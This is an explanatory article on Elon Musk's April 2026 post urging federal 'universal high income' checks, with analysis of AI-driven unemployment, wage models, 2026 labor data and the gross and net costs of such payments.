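# Elon Musk's April 2026 call for a federal "universal high income"

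## What Musk posted and what the proposal assumes

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a payment to everyone large enough to live well on without working. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had used the phrase since 2023 to predict what life would be like with very capable machines. In April 2026 he recommended it to the US government in a two-sentence post on X, the social network he owns. He wrote that "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" was "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government." He added that "there will not be inflation" because AI and robotics would produce "goods & services far in excess of the increase in the money supply."

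Musk published the post at 12:05 a.m. Eastern time on Friday 17 April. That time comes from the post's identifying number, in which X encodes the time of posting, and which appears in the link in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026). It was still Thursday evening further west, which is probably why some accounts, including *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), date the post to 16 April. Musk then pinned it to the top of his profile, and it was still there when Fox Business reported the first reactions in *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

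International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reported more than 11 million views of Musk's post, The Washington Times (2026) reported 32 million views and 126,000 likes within hours, and later reports put the view count at almost 38 million. X counts a view every time a post appears on someone's screen, including repeat appearances, so these figures are weak evidence of support. The Washington Times found the replies largely skeptical.

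### What the post left out

Musk did not specify an amount. "High" could mean the median wage or several times that, and the cost of the proposal depends almost entirely on the amount. In February, Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that Musk had said little about what the income would look like.

He did not say who would qualify either, and news outlets differed on this. The Washington Times described payments to Americans whose jobs AI had displaced, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described large, recurring checks to every citizen. The first program resembles unemployment insurance for jobs lost to AI, while the second would also pay people who still have jobs, including rich people. The word "universal" favors eWeek's reading, as does Musk's frequent talk of work becoming optional for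 everyone, but the post itself is ambiguous because it ties the checks to unemployment.

Musk's April post did not say how the payments would be funded. His reassurance about the money supply suggests, but does not establish, that he had newly created dollars in mind, since a payment funded entirely by taxes moves existing money around and need not add to the total. The post also gave no start date and named no bill or agency that would carry out the plan. He returned to the mechanics in a June 2026 post on Treasury payments.

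### The terms

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of their other income and with no work requirement. "Basic" means that the payment covers a minimum standard of living, which most people would expect to top up with wages. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, contrasts this minimum with Musk's version, in which he expects machines to produce so much that the economy can give everyone a far higher standard of living. Fox Business adds that many supporters of a high income want to end the need to work, whereas a basic income supports people who keep working.

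The money supply is the total amount of money the public holds. The usual US measure, M2, counts cash, bank deposits and similar balances. Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices, and deflation is a fall in it. For example, televisions can get cheaper every year while inflation runs at 4 percent, because rising rent and food prices push the average up.

Musk has his own short rule connecting these things, which he set out in an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2025) published, he says that prices fall when the output of goods and services grows faster than the money supply and rise when it grows more slowly. If the public holds 5 percent more dollars and businesses have 5 percent more to sell, prices on this rule stay about where they were. If businesses have 10 percent more to sell, prices drop. "It's that simple," he told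 Kamath. (Economists would add at least one more term, how quickly people spend the money they hold.)

In the second sentence of the April post, Musk applies this rule to the checks. Handing out new money ordinarily raises prices because people have more dollars to spend on the same goods. According to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, the reasoning is that falling prices become the bigger danger if robots expand output dramatically. The government could then send out a great deal of money and do no more than offset deflation already under way.

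### Four claims

The post is short enough to take apart completely. It makes or presupposes four claims:

1. AI will cause unemployment, and enough of it to need a national response. Musk takes this as given.
2. Checks from the federal government are the best response. "Best" is a comparison, but Musk names no alternative, such as retraining, ordinary unemployment insurance or giving people shares in AI companies.
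3. The output of goods and services will grow much faster than the money supply, even after the checks have added to it. This is a forecast about two growth rates.
4. There will therefore be no inflation. Musk infers this from the third claim by way of his rule.

A person can accept some of these assumptions and reject others. Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president in 2020 on a basic income, replied that AI would clearly end up funding a universal income and urged people to get started. His reply doesn't commit him to any view about the money supply. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance minister, disputed nearly all of the assumptions. As Fox Business quotes him, Sanyal granted that AI would cause dislocation but expected new jobs in the medium term, denied that machine output would outgrow money and demand, and predicted that the payments would "bankrupt any government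 that attempts it."

The first and third claims both require AI to become very capable, but they could come true at different times. Software could put accountants and call-center staff out of work years before robots build enough houses or grow enough food to affect prices. In that case, the government would be mailing checks before the extra goods existed.

In November 2025, Musk told Kamath that AI had not yet raised productivity enough for output to grow faster than the money supply, which he said was growing so quickly because of federal deficits of around $2 trillion a year. He guessed that output would pull ahead in three years or less, or by about the end of 2028. By that estimate, large checks funded with new money in 2026 could have been inflationary. The post is consistent with the interview only because it gives no start date, and that is probably the omission that matters most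 to his claim about inflation.

### From a basic income to a high one

Musk had been predicting some version of this for almost ten years. In November 2016, he told CNBC there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a basic income "or something like that" (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*). He was firmer three months later at the World Government Summit in Dubai, where Newsweek quoted him as saying, "I don't think we're going to have a choice." He gave the example of driving, which he called the largest single source of employment, and thought self-driving vehicles could leave 12 to 15 percent of the workforce unemployed within 20 years.

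Musk had already made much of the 2026 argument in Dubai, as the fuller quotation from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2017) shows. He said robots would do more and more jobs better than people, output would be extremely high, and "almost everything will get very cheap." He said these were things he thought would probably happen, not things he wanted. He called finding meaning without a job a "much harder challenge" than the money.

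In 2018 Musk was still writing that a universal income would be necessary if AI took over most human jobs. He introduced the new phrase in November 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, during the UK's AI Safety Summit: "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income." *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) noted that he did not explain how the two differed. He did say that eventually no job would be needed and people would work for personal satisfaction, if at all.

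In the Kamath interview two years later, Musk gave a timeline. He said work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10 or 15, in the way that growing vegetables is optional for someone who lives near a shop. He also said that in the long term money itself "disappears as a concept," because people who can have anything they want no longer need a system for directing one another's labor. This seems somewhat inconsistent with a plan to send everyone money. The most charitable reading is that the checks are for the years in between, when people still need dollars to buy things and many can no longer earn them.

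By January 2026, Musk was promising "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money" (quoted in Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month.

Almost all of these statements are predictions, and Musk often added that they would come true whether he liked it or not. He used "universal high income" to describe how well people would live, but in the April post he called on the federal government to act. International Business Times judged the post his most explicit endorsement of federal checks as the way to provide that income, and nothing in the earlier record contradicts that. If machines make everything nearly free, living standards will rise with or without checks, so a forecast of abundance doesn't justify sending them. The case for payments has to start from people who lose their wages while prices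 are still well above zero.

After a July interview with *The Economist*, Musk was still calling for a universal high income in September. That month, Barrington (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that he had told a global audience Washington should start sending people money.

### The White House remarks of September 2026

On 29 September Musk joined other technology executives for lunch with President Donald Trump. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) places him at Trump's left, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia on the other side. Afterward the group spoke to reporters outside the West Wing. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), Musk spoke for 94 seconds of the roughly 32-minute session.

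He used them to describe an "age of abundance," which he considered by far the most likely outcome. He said people would then have a universal high income, not just a basic one, and robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present was getting, including him. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) records that a reporter then called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and gave the example of the human "computers" who once filled whole buildings working out bank interest by hand. He said nobody wanted to go back to that.

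According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, Musk also cited the president in saying that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong, and he predicted that roles would evolve and not vanish en masse. He was playing down the AI unemployment that he had proposed to remedy with federal checks five months earlier, in April, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. They are consistent if the job losses are well in the future and the labor market holds up until then, which is roughly how Hilotin interprets him, but in that case the checks have nothing to remedy yet. The setting may explain some of the difference, since he was standing next to a president who wanted to talk about a strong economy. In the remarks that these reporters quote, Musk again describes universal high income as something that will happen, and he does not mention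 federal checks.

### Whether anyone in government has taken it up

Public reporting shows no bill in Congress or federal agency that had adopted the proposal by early December 2026. The politicians most sympathetic to cash payments did not quickly endorse it. A week after the post, Semafor reported in *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) that House progressives doubted that Musk and other technology billionaires were sincere in supporting such payments.

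The nearest official idea came from Trump, who in September promised Americans $5,000 each if Republicans won the November midterm elections. *Bessent says he's supportive of $5,000 checks for Americans* (Bloomberg News, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed the plan without detailing how to offset the cost. *Trump wants to send Americans money* (Barrow, Mascaro and Boak, 2026) puts that cost at more than $1.3 trillion for 270 million adults, against an annual deficit already near $1.8 trillion, and notes that only Congress can authorize the spending. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said he would prepare legislation. Other members of both parties ridiculed the idea, and the Democrats won the midterms.

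Trump's checks had little to do with Musk's. Trump presented them as a dividend from a strong economy, with no connection to jobs lost to AI, and a single $5,000 payment is not enough to live on. By October, according to MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026), politicians in both parties were becoming more open to a different response to AI, "universal basic capital," which would give people shares to own.

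## Will AI cause the unemployment the checks are meant to answer?

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk said AI would first replace jobs that people do at a computer or on a phone, because it would "very soon" do all of them better than any person. He said it already wrote software better than at least 90 percent of professional software engineers, and he expected it to reach what he calls Stockfish level, after the chess program that easily beats the world's best players. He expected physical jobs to go later, once humanoid robots could act as the hands of large AI models, but agreed with his interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that the robots were not yet good enough for assembly work. After that, he said, work would be as optional as growing vegetables, a comparison he had also used with Kamath.

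Musk did not expect this to go smoothly. He again gave the example of the human "computers," but added that change this time is "radically accelerated." The speed matters because people who lose a job need time to find or train for another.

The digital half of his forecast is plausible on current evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, cites models that complete increasingly long software tasks and the apparent resolution, with AI, of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But AI can be better than most people at most computer work without putting those people out of work, and economists disagree about whether job losses would follow.

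### The argument from history

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* gives the standard free-market reply. The libertarian magazine accepts that AI will push prices down. It denies that mass unemployment will follow, because machines have been taking over human tasks for roughly 300 years and the number of jobs has kept rising. Farms and factories employ fewer people than they did, and those people's descendants do something else. (Reason also thinks the checks themselves would discourage work, which is a separate question.)

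Reason's main example is translation, which AI has done fairly well for a long time. When the journalist Timothy Lee looked at the industry in 2023, prices had fallen and customers were buying more translation. Some translators had specialized in legal or medical texts, where a human still had to check the result. Others used AI to do more work, and some left the industry. Reason adds that people like dealing with people, so there will be a market for human company even if machines can do everything.

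The total number of jobs is a weak measure of AI's effect on employment, because it can grow with the population even while a smaller share of people work. The translation example also describes the AI of 2023, and the translators who moved into law and medicine depended on customers in those fields not trusting machine translation.

The larger problem is that past machines replaced only some human abilities. A farmhand who lost out to a combine harvester could take an office job that no machine could do. Musk predicts that this time there will be no such work to move to. Three centuries of history can't settle whether he is right, because no earlier machine could do every kind of work.

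### How machines raise the demand for labor

The historical pattern has several causes, and each of them depends on people still being needed for something.

Suppose AI lets a translator finish three times as many pages in a day. Each page costs less to produce, so the price falls and customers order more. If orders more than triple, agencies need more translators, but if orders only double, they need fewer. In radiology, demand seems to have grown faster than productivity. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, as saying that hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can get through far more scans with AI.

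Customers who pay less for translation can also spend the savings on other things, which creates work in other industries. The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* makes this point against Musk and adds that workers with better machines can earn more.

Finally, new technology creates new tasks, though Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give this less weight than most economists do. They argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI combines old mental steps in a new way: deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. If machines can already do each step, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

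The other mechanisms also create jobs for people only if people do the added work. If customers order three times as many translated pages but AI can do the work without a translator, computers will fill the extra orders. The same condition applies to spending that moves to other industries.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage

Reason's fallback argument is that people will keep a comparative advantage even if AI is better at everything. This is a real result in economics. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 tax returns or 10 lesson plans with an hour of computing time, while a person can produce one of either in an hour. The AI is better at both, but each lesson plan it writes means 10 fewer tax returns, while each one the person writes means only one fewer. As long as computing time is limited, it makes sense for the AI to do taxes and the person to write lesson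 plans.

Now suppose that an hour of computing costs $5. A school can get a lesson plan from the machine for 50 cents, so it will not pay a person more than 50 cents for an hour's work. The same person would earn 5 cents an hour doing tax returns, so specializing in lesson plans raises the wage tenfold but still leaves it too low to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that hiring the person makes sense at some wage, but the cost of the machine limits how high that wage can be.

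Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns this into a model of an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. For a worker whose skills compete directly with AI, the wage settles at

*wage = A × C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to replace an hour of the worker's most demanding task, and *A* is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. Other workers earn less than that. Since *A* and *C* both settle at fixed values while total computing power keeps growing, the economy outgrows wages, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

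Restrepo also explains why AI would not leave some essential jobs entirely to people, as the textbook example of trade suggests it would. If people did all the farming and AI did everything else, food output would stay flat while other output kept growing. The limited supply of food would hold back the whole economy until it became profitable to use machines on farms too. In Restrepo's model, the only work left exclusively to people is work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and live performance.

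Yet Restrepo shows that total wages in this economy are at least as high as they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so their labor must be worth at least that much. Individual workers can still lose a great deal, because the argument applies only to total wages. It also assumes that workers need nothing scarce other than skill and computing power. If they need land or energy, businesses using AI will bid against them for it.

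### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh's model includes ordinary capital, and its results are much worse for wages. They break all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Output depends on getting all the tasks done, so whichever input is scarce earns a premium.

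At first, labor is scarce. Machines make the economy richer, the remaining human tasks hold it back, and wages rise. As the line moves up, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks until there are plenty of them for each one. Let *K* be the stock of machines and *L* the amount of labor, in units that do equal amounts of work, and let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do. From the model's equations, workers earn more than machines do for the same work only while

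*s < K / (K + L)*

With four units of machines for each unit of labor, the premium disappears once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, even though people still have to do the other 20 percent. Building more machines raises that threshold, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

They simulated four paths:

- Machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output and wages both keep rising, at about the pace of the past century.
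- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is much faster, and wages collapse as the end approaches.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Growth is roughly ten times the normal rate, and wages collapse sooner.
- AI automates many office jobs in a burst, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

In this model, wages rise while automation is still far from complete, as they have over the last 300 years, so history is compatible with all four paths. Musk's account starts like the last path and ends like the second or third. How long the checks would be needed depends on whether the collapse in wages is temporary or permanent.

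How long people keep doing the tasks that are hard to automate depends largely on robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's equations to account for seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy but which can take a machine far more computing than mathematics does. If essential physical work is expensive enough to automate, people will go on doing it for a long time and keep a share of national income. A plumber could therefore do well for years after AI has taken over accounting. Musk is trying to build robots that would take over the physical work too.

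The demand for human company could also keep wages up. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs," and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He treats the preference for people as an extra cost that enough computing power can overcome, although he expects some social work to stay human. Reason's argument therefore seems to give good grounds for expecting some jobs to survive, but weaker grounds for expecting them to pay well or to employ most people.

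### Low pay instead of unemployment

None of these models includes unemployment. Korinek and Suh assume that everyone who offers to work finds work, as does Restrepo, so workers are harmed only through low pay. In practice, unemployment would follow if the going wage fell below the legal minimum or below what people would accept, or if workers needed time to change occupations.

Karl Widerquist, a longtime advocate of basic income, thinks low pay is already the real problem. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he points out that unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, despite half a century of enormous automation. He argues that inequality, wage stagnation and insecurity have got worse. Someone whose job becomes obsolete usually finds another, often at the bottom of the labor market. Widerquist writes that minimum-wage workers live worse now than minimum-wage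 workers did in the 1950s, when the economy produced a quarter as much as it does now.

Widerquist is probably too quick to blame machines for all of this. The buying power of the minimum wage, for example, depends mostly on how often legislators raise it. But his objection affects who should get a check. Some outlets read Musk's post as proposing a program for people left jobless by AI. A bookkeeper who now stocks shelves for half the pay would get nothing from that program but would receive a universal payment. Widerquist also concludes that a basic income is already needed, whether or not AI ever causes mass unemployment.

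### The US labor market in late 2026

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. In the year to November, the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

November's 4% unemployment rate makes the labor market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force also shrank, by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million in a year. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so if AI had driven these people out of the labor force, the rate would not include the unemployment Musk predicts.

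The Bureau of Labor Statistics' other figures make that unlikely on any large scale. The number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, and the share of the population with jobs has hardly changed since January. Low immigration partly explains the weak job growth. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who says that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

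Pay looks worse than employment. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less. That fits Widerquist's complaint, but one year in which prices rose faster than wages is poor evidence about automation.

AI is also creating jobs at the moment, because companies are spending so much on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data center construction and the accompanying rise in stock prices had together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Without them, the rate might be around 4.3 percent, still lower than a year ago. Furman cautions that the estimate comes from one model and that the effect would reverse if the boom ended.

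### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

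Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the three least exposed. For this age group, employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the least exposed. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent.

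This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. They didn't lay off more of them, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks outright, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it as a helper.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The most serious complication is that exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so a bad market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation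 cuts that gap to about 9 points. But that adjustment may go too far if AI hurts graduates because it has learned what colleges teach.

The pattern is still hard to explain without AI playing some part, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and persists when the researchers exclude technology firms. It is also a different problem from the one in Musk's post. A 23-year-old who never gets a first job as a programmer may take another job or stay in school, and neither outcome would appear in the unemployment figures as a job destroyed by AI.

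### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

News reports usually rely on a different number, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that the firm counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. In November alone, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October.

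The count is weak evidence. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn’t buying* (2026) explains that the count records what employers say, and that nobody checks whether AI was the real cause. Investors would rather hear about AI than about bad planning. Mihov told 冯 that big technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse for letting them go. The count also includes planned cuts, some of which stretch over years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The jump from October to November also suggests that a few large announcements can change the monthly total substantially.

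Even at face value, the number equals only about 2 percent of the 6.9 million Americans who were out of work in November, and many of the people who lost these jobs will have found others.

The overall decline in announced job cuts is only partly reassuring. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts through November at 692,510, down 41 percent from the year before. By her figures, government employers, whose cuts fell by 92 percent, account for more than half of that drop, while technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than in 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the companies citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer products, which are tying automation to long-term plans. Layoff counts also omit jobs that employers stop filling, which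 account for most of the effect on young workers in the payroll data.

### Productivity

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would be growing very fast, because businesses would be producing the same amount with fewer people. In July, Furman told 冯 that US labor productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total over that period. In November he called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large." He expects growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

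Slow adoption explains much of this. Furman estimates that only about a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most have yet to use it on any scale. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on employment and think most of the transition is probably still ahead. Companies could catch up quickly with what AI can already do, so the calm labor market of 2026 is not a reason to dismiss Musk's forecast. But a universal check sent out now would go mostly to people who still have their jobs.

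## How a high income differs from a basic one, and what it would cost

Whether Musk has proposed a new policy depends on what "basic" means. If it means enough to cover basic needs, a payment large enough to live well on is a different policy. Musk uses "basic" this way. In an earlier post that Gizmodo quotes, he promised "universal high income (not merely basic income)" and said everyone would have "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else."

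"Basic" can also mean a floor under whatever else a person earns, which is how Widerquist uses it in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. The lowest income anyone can have today is zero, and a universal payment raises that minimum. Someone who lives on the payment alone still has the lowest income in the country, however large the payment is, so a universal high income is just a large basic income. Widerquist therefore calls Musk's version "little more than a rebranding." He says he and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs have argued for decades for the highest basic income an economy can sustain, and never thought a bigger payment needed a different name.

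Widerquist seems right about the definition. Some advocates define a basic income without mentioning its size, and others say it must at least cover basic needs. Musk's payment would meet both definitions. The two men still want different things. Widerquist's "highest sustainable" payment is limited by what the economy can support in a given year, while Musk has never named a limit.

### What Musk has left undefined

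In January 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote in Metatrends' *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)* that he had asked Musk how a universal high income might work. Musk answered, "this is my intuition but I don't know how to do it," and said he welcomed ideas. When Musk called for the checks three months later, he still had not provided the details.

Those details change the cost enormously. Take a payment of $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year:

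- If only people without jobs qualified, paying all 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November would cost about $250 billion a year. Paying all 340 million people in the country would cost $12.2 trillion, roughly 50 times as much. Fortune (2026) describes the income as unconditional, which fits the larger program.
- About 73 million of those people are children. Paying only adults would save $2.6 trillion a year, and paying children half would save $1.3 trillion.
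- Musk did not say whether residents who are not US citizens would qualify. Every million people the government includes or leaves out changes the cost by $36 billion.
- A retiree who gets $24,000 a year from Social Security might keep it and receive the new payment on top. If the payment replaced Social Security instead, the extra cost for that person would be only $12,000.
- Musk says AI will make everyone in the world rich, but he has proposed checks from one government. Sending $3,000 a month to 8 billion people would cost almost ten times US GDP, so people elsewhere would depend on their own governments or on falling prices.

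Whether $3,000 a month counts as "high" also depends on the household. A single person would get $36,000 a year, more than twice the official poverty line for someone living alone but less than the median adult's income of about $40,000 in 2024. Two adults with three children would get $180,000 if the children received the full amount, well above the median of about $110,000 for households of that kind.

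### The gross cost

Gross cost is the sum of all the payments, before subtracting any taxes that recipients pay to fund them. The table shows the gross cost of four possible payment amounts, each for about 340 million recipients.

| Payment | Gross cost per year | Share of 2024 GDP ($29.3 trillion) | Share of fiscal 2026 federal spending ($7.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | $4.1 trillion | 14% | 55% |
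| $16,000 a year per adult, $8,000 per child | $4.9 trillion | 17% | 66% |
| $3,000 a month | $12.2 trillion | 42% | 165% |
| $4,000 a month | $16.3 trillion | 56% | 221% |

Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month for adults in his presidential campaign. The second row shows a payment set just above the poverty line. Particle.news' *Musk’s ‘Universal High Income’ Idea Draws Fresh Scrutiny Over Funding and Jobs* attributes the $3,000 example to Diamandis. It is a news summary and a weak source, and Musk has not adopted the number.

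The last row approximates a benchmark that Diamandis took from Daniel Schreiber, the chief executive of the insurer Lemonade. Schreiber sets a universal high income at about 120 percent of median wages, which Metatrends calls an upper-middle-class income. Applying that percentage to the median adult's income gives $48,000 a year, or $4,000 a month. A benchmark based on wages would probably be higher, because the median used here also counts adults without jobs.

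The GDP shares are slightly too high for late 2026, because the economy has grown since 2024. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter. If GDP in current dollars has risen by 5 percent a year since 2024, it is now about $32 trillion, and $3,000 a month would cost 38 percent of it.

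The existing federal budget could not cover payments of that size. According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), the government spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September, including $1.36 trillion on servicing its debt, and collected $5.40 trillion. If Congress kept servicing the debt but abolished everything else, including Social Security, Medicare and the armed forces, the money saved would give each person just under $1,500 a month, and the government would still have a $2 trillion deficit.

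The size of the economy also limits how high the income could be. Dividing all of 2024 GDP equally among 340 million people would give each person about $86,000 a year, or $7,200 a month. The government could never pay out that much, because GDP also includes new factories, schools and everything else that people don't take home as income. For now, a "high" income would have to be well below $7,200 a month.

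### Penthouses for everyone

Musk responds that today's output is the wrong baseline. After the April post, an X user asked him, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* reports that Musk replied, "AI/Robotics will mean everyone can have a penthouse if they want," because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy." He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of this future. They depict a civilization in which machines provide everything and nobody uses money, so they give no basis for deciding how large the checks should be.

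An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" suggests an economy at least a thousand times larger. In that economy, $3,000 a month at today's prices would cost about 0.04 percent of GDP, and the objection about cost would disappear. (There would still be only so many top floors in Manhattan.)

An economy growing at 4.3 percent a year would take about 164 years to become a thousand times larger. At 25 percent a year, which no large economy has sustained, it would take 31 years. To get there in ten years, output would have to double every year. Musk expects AI to speed up growth radically, and it might, but workers who lose their jobs before then would need checks that a much smaller economy could fund.

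The payment could instead be set as a share of GDP. About 14 percent would give everyone $1,000 a month today, and $10,000 a month at today's prices if the economy grew tenfold. Musk hasn't suggested this, but it would allow a basic income to grow into a high one without anyone having to predict when.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost overstates what a universal payment takes from anyone, because many people would be paying for their own checks.

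Suppose a country has two taxpayers. Ana earns $20,000 a year and Ben earns $100,000. The government sends each of them $12,000, so the gross cost is $24,000. It raises the money with a new 20 percent tax on their earnings.

| | Earnings | Payment | New tax | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| Ben | $100,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |

Ben is $8,000 worse off and Ana is $8,000 better off. The net cost is therefore $8,000, a third of the gross cost. The other $16,000, made up of Ben's $12,000 and $4,000 of Ana's, goes to the same people who paid it in taxes. The government could get the same result by taxing Ben $8,000 and sending it to Ana.

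Net cost is the better measure of how much money changes hands, but it leaves out the higher tax rates needed to cover the gross cost. To send out $24,000, the government had to add a 20 percent tax on everything either person earns. Ana comes out ahead overall, but she keeps only 80 cents of each additional dollar she earns, before any other taxes.

The net cost is lower than the gross cost only if a tax recovers some of the money. If the government created $24,000 and mailed it out, neither person would pay anything back, and the two costs would be the same. Musk has named no tax to fund the checks, so critics of his April post aren't necessarily wrong to use the gross figure.

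### How Widerquist and Rossbach get 2.67 percent

Widerquist and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar estimate that a basic income that ends official poverty would have a net cost of $783.7 billion a year. That is 2.67 percent of 2024 GDP and far below every gross cost in the table.

They start with the payment in that table's second row, $16,000 for each adult and $8,000 for each child. They then imagine a tax that takes back half of a household's other income until the household has repaid its whole payment. If *U* is the household's total payment and *Y* is its other income, then

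*net benefit = U − 0.5 × Y*

The tax stops when income reaches twice the payment, where the net benefit is zero. A single adult breaks even at $32,000. Two adults with two children receive $48,000 and break even at $96,000. If they earn $90,000, they pay $45,000 in tax, leaving a net benefit of $3,000.

Widerquist and Rossbach applied this formula to household incomes in an annual Census Bureau survey, weighted the results to represent the whole country, and added up the net benefit of every household that gained. Their estimate falls from $4.86 trillion to $784 billion in two steps:

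1. About $3.05 trillion of the payments goes to households above their break-even points. These households make up nearly two-thirds of the population, and the tax takes back everything they receive.
2. The other $1.81 trillion goes to 50 million households, with 130 million people, that come out ahead. They pay back $1.03 trillion of it through the tax on their other income.

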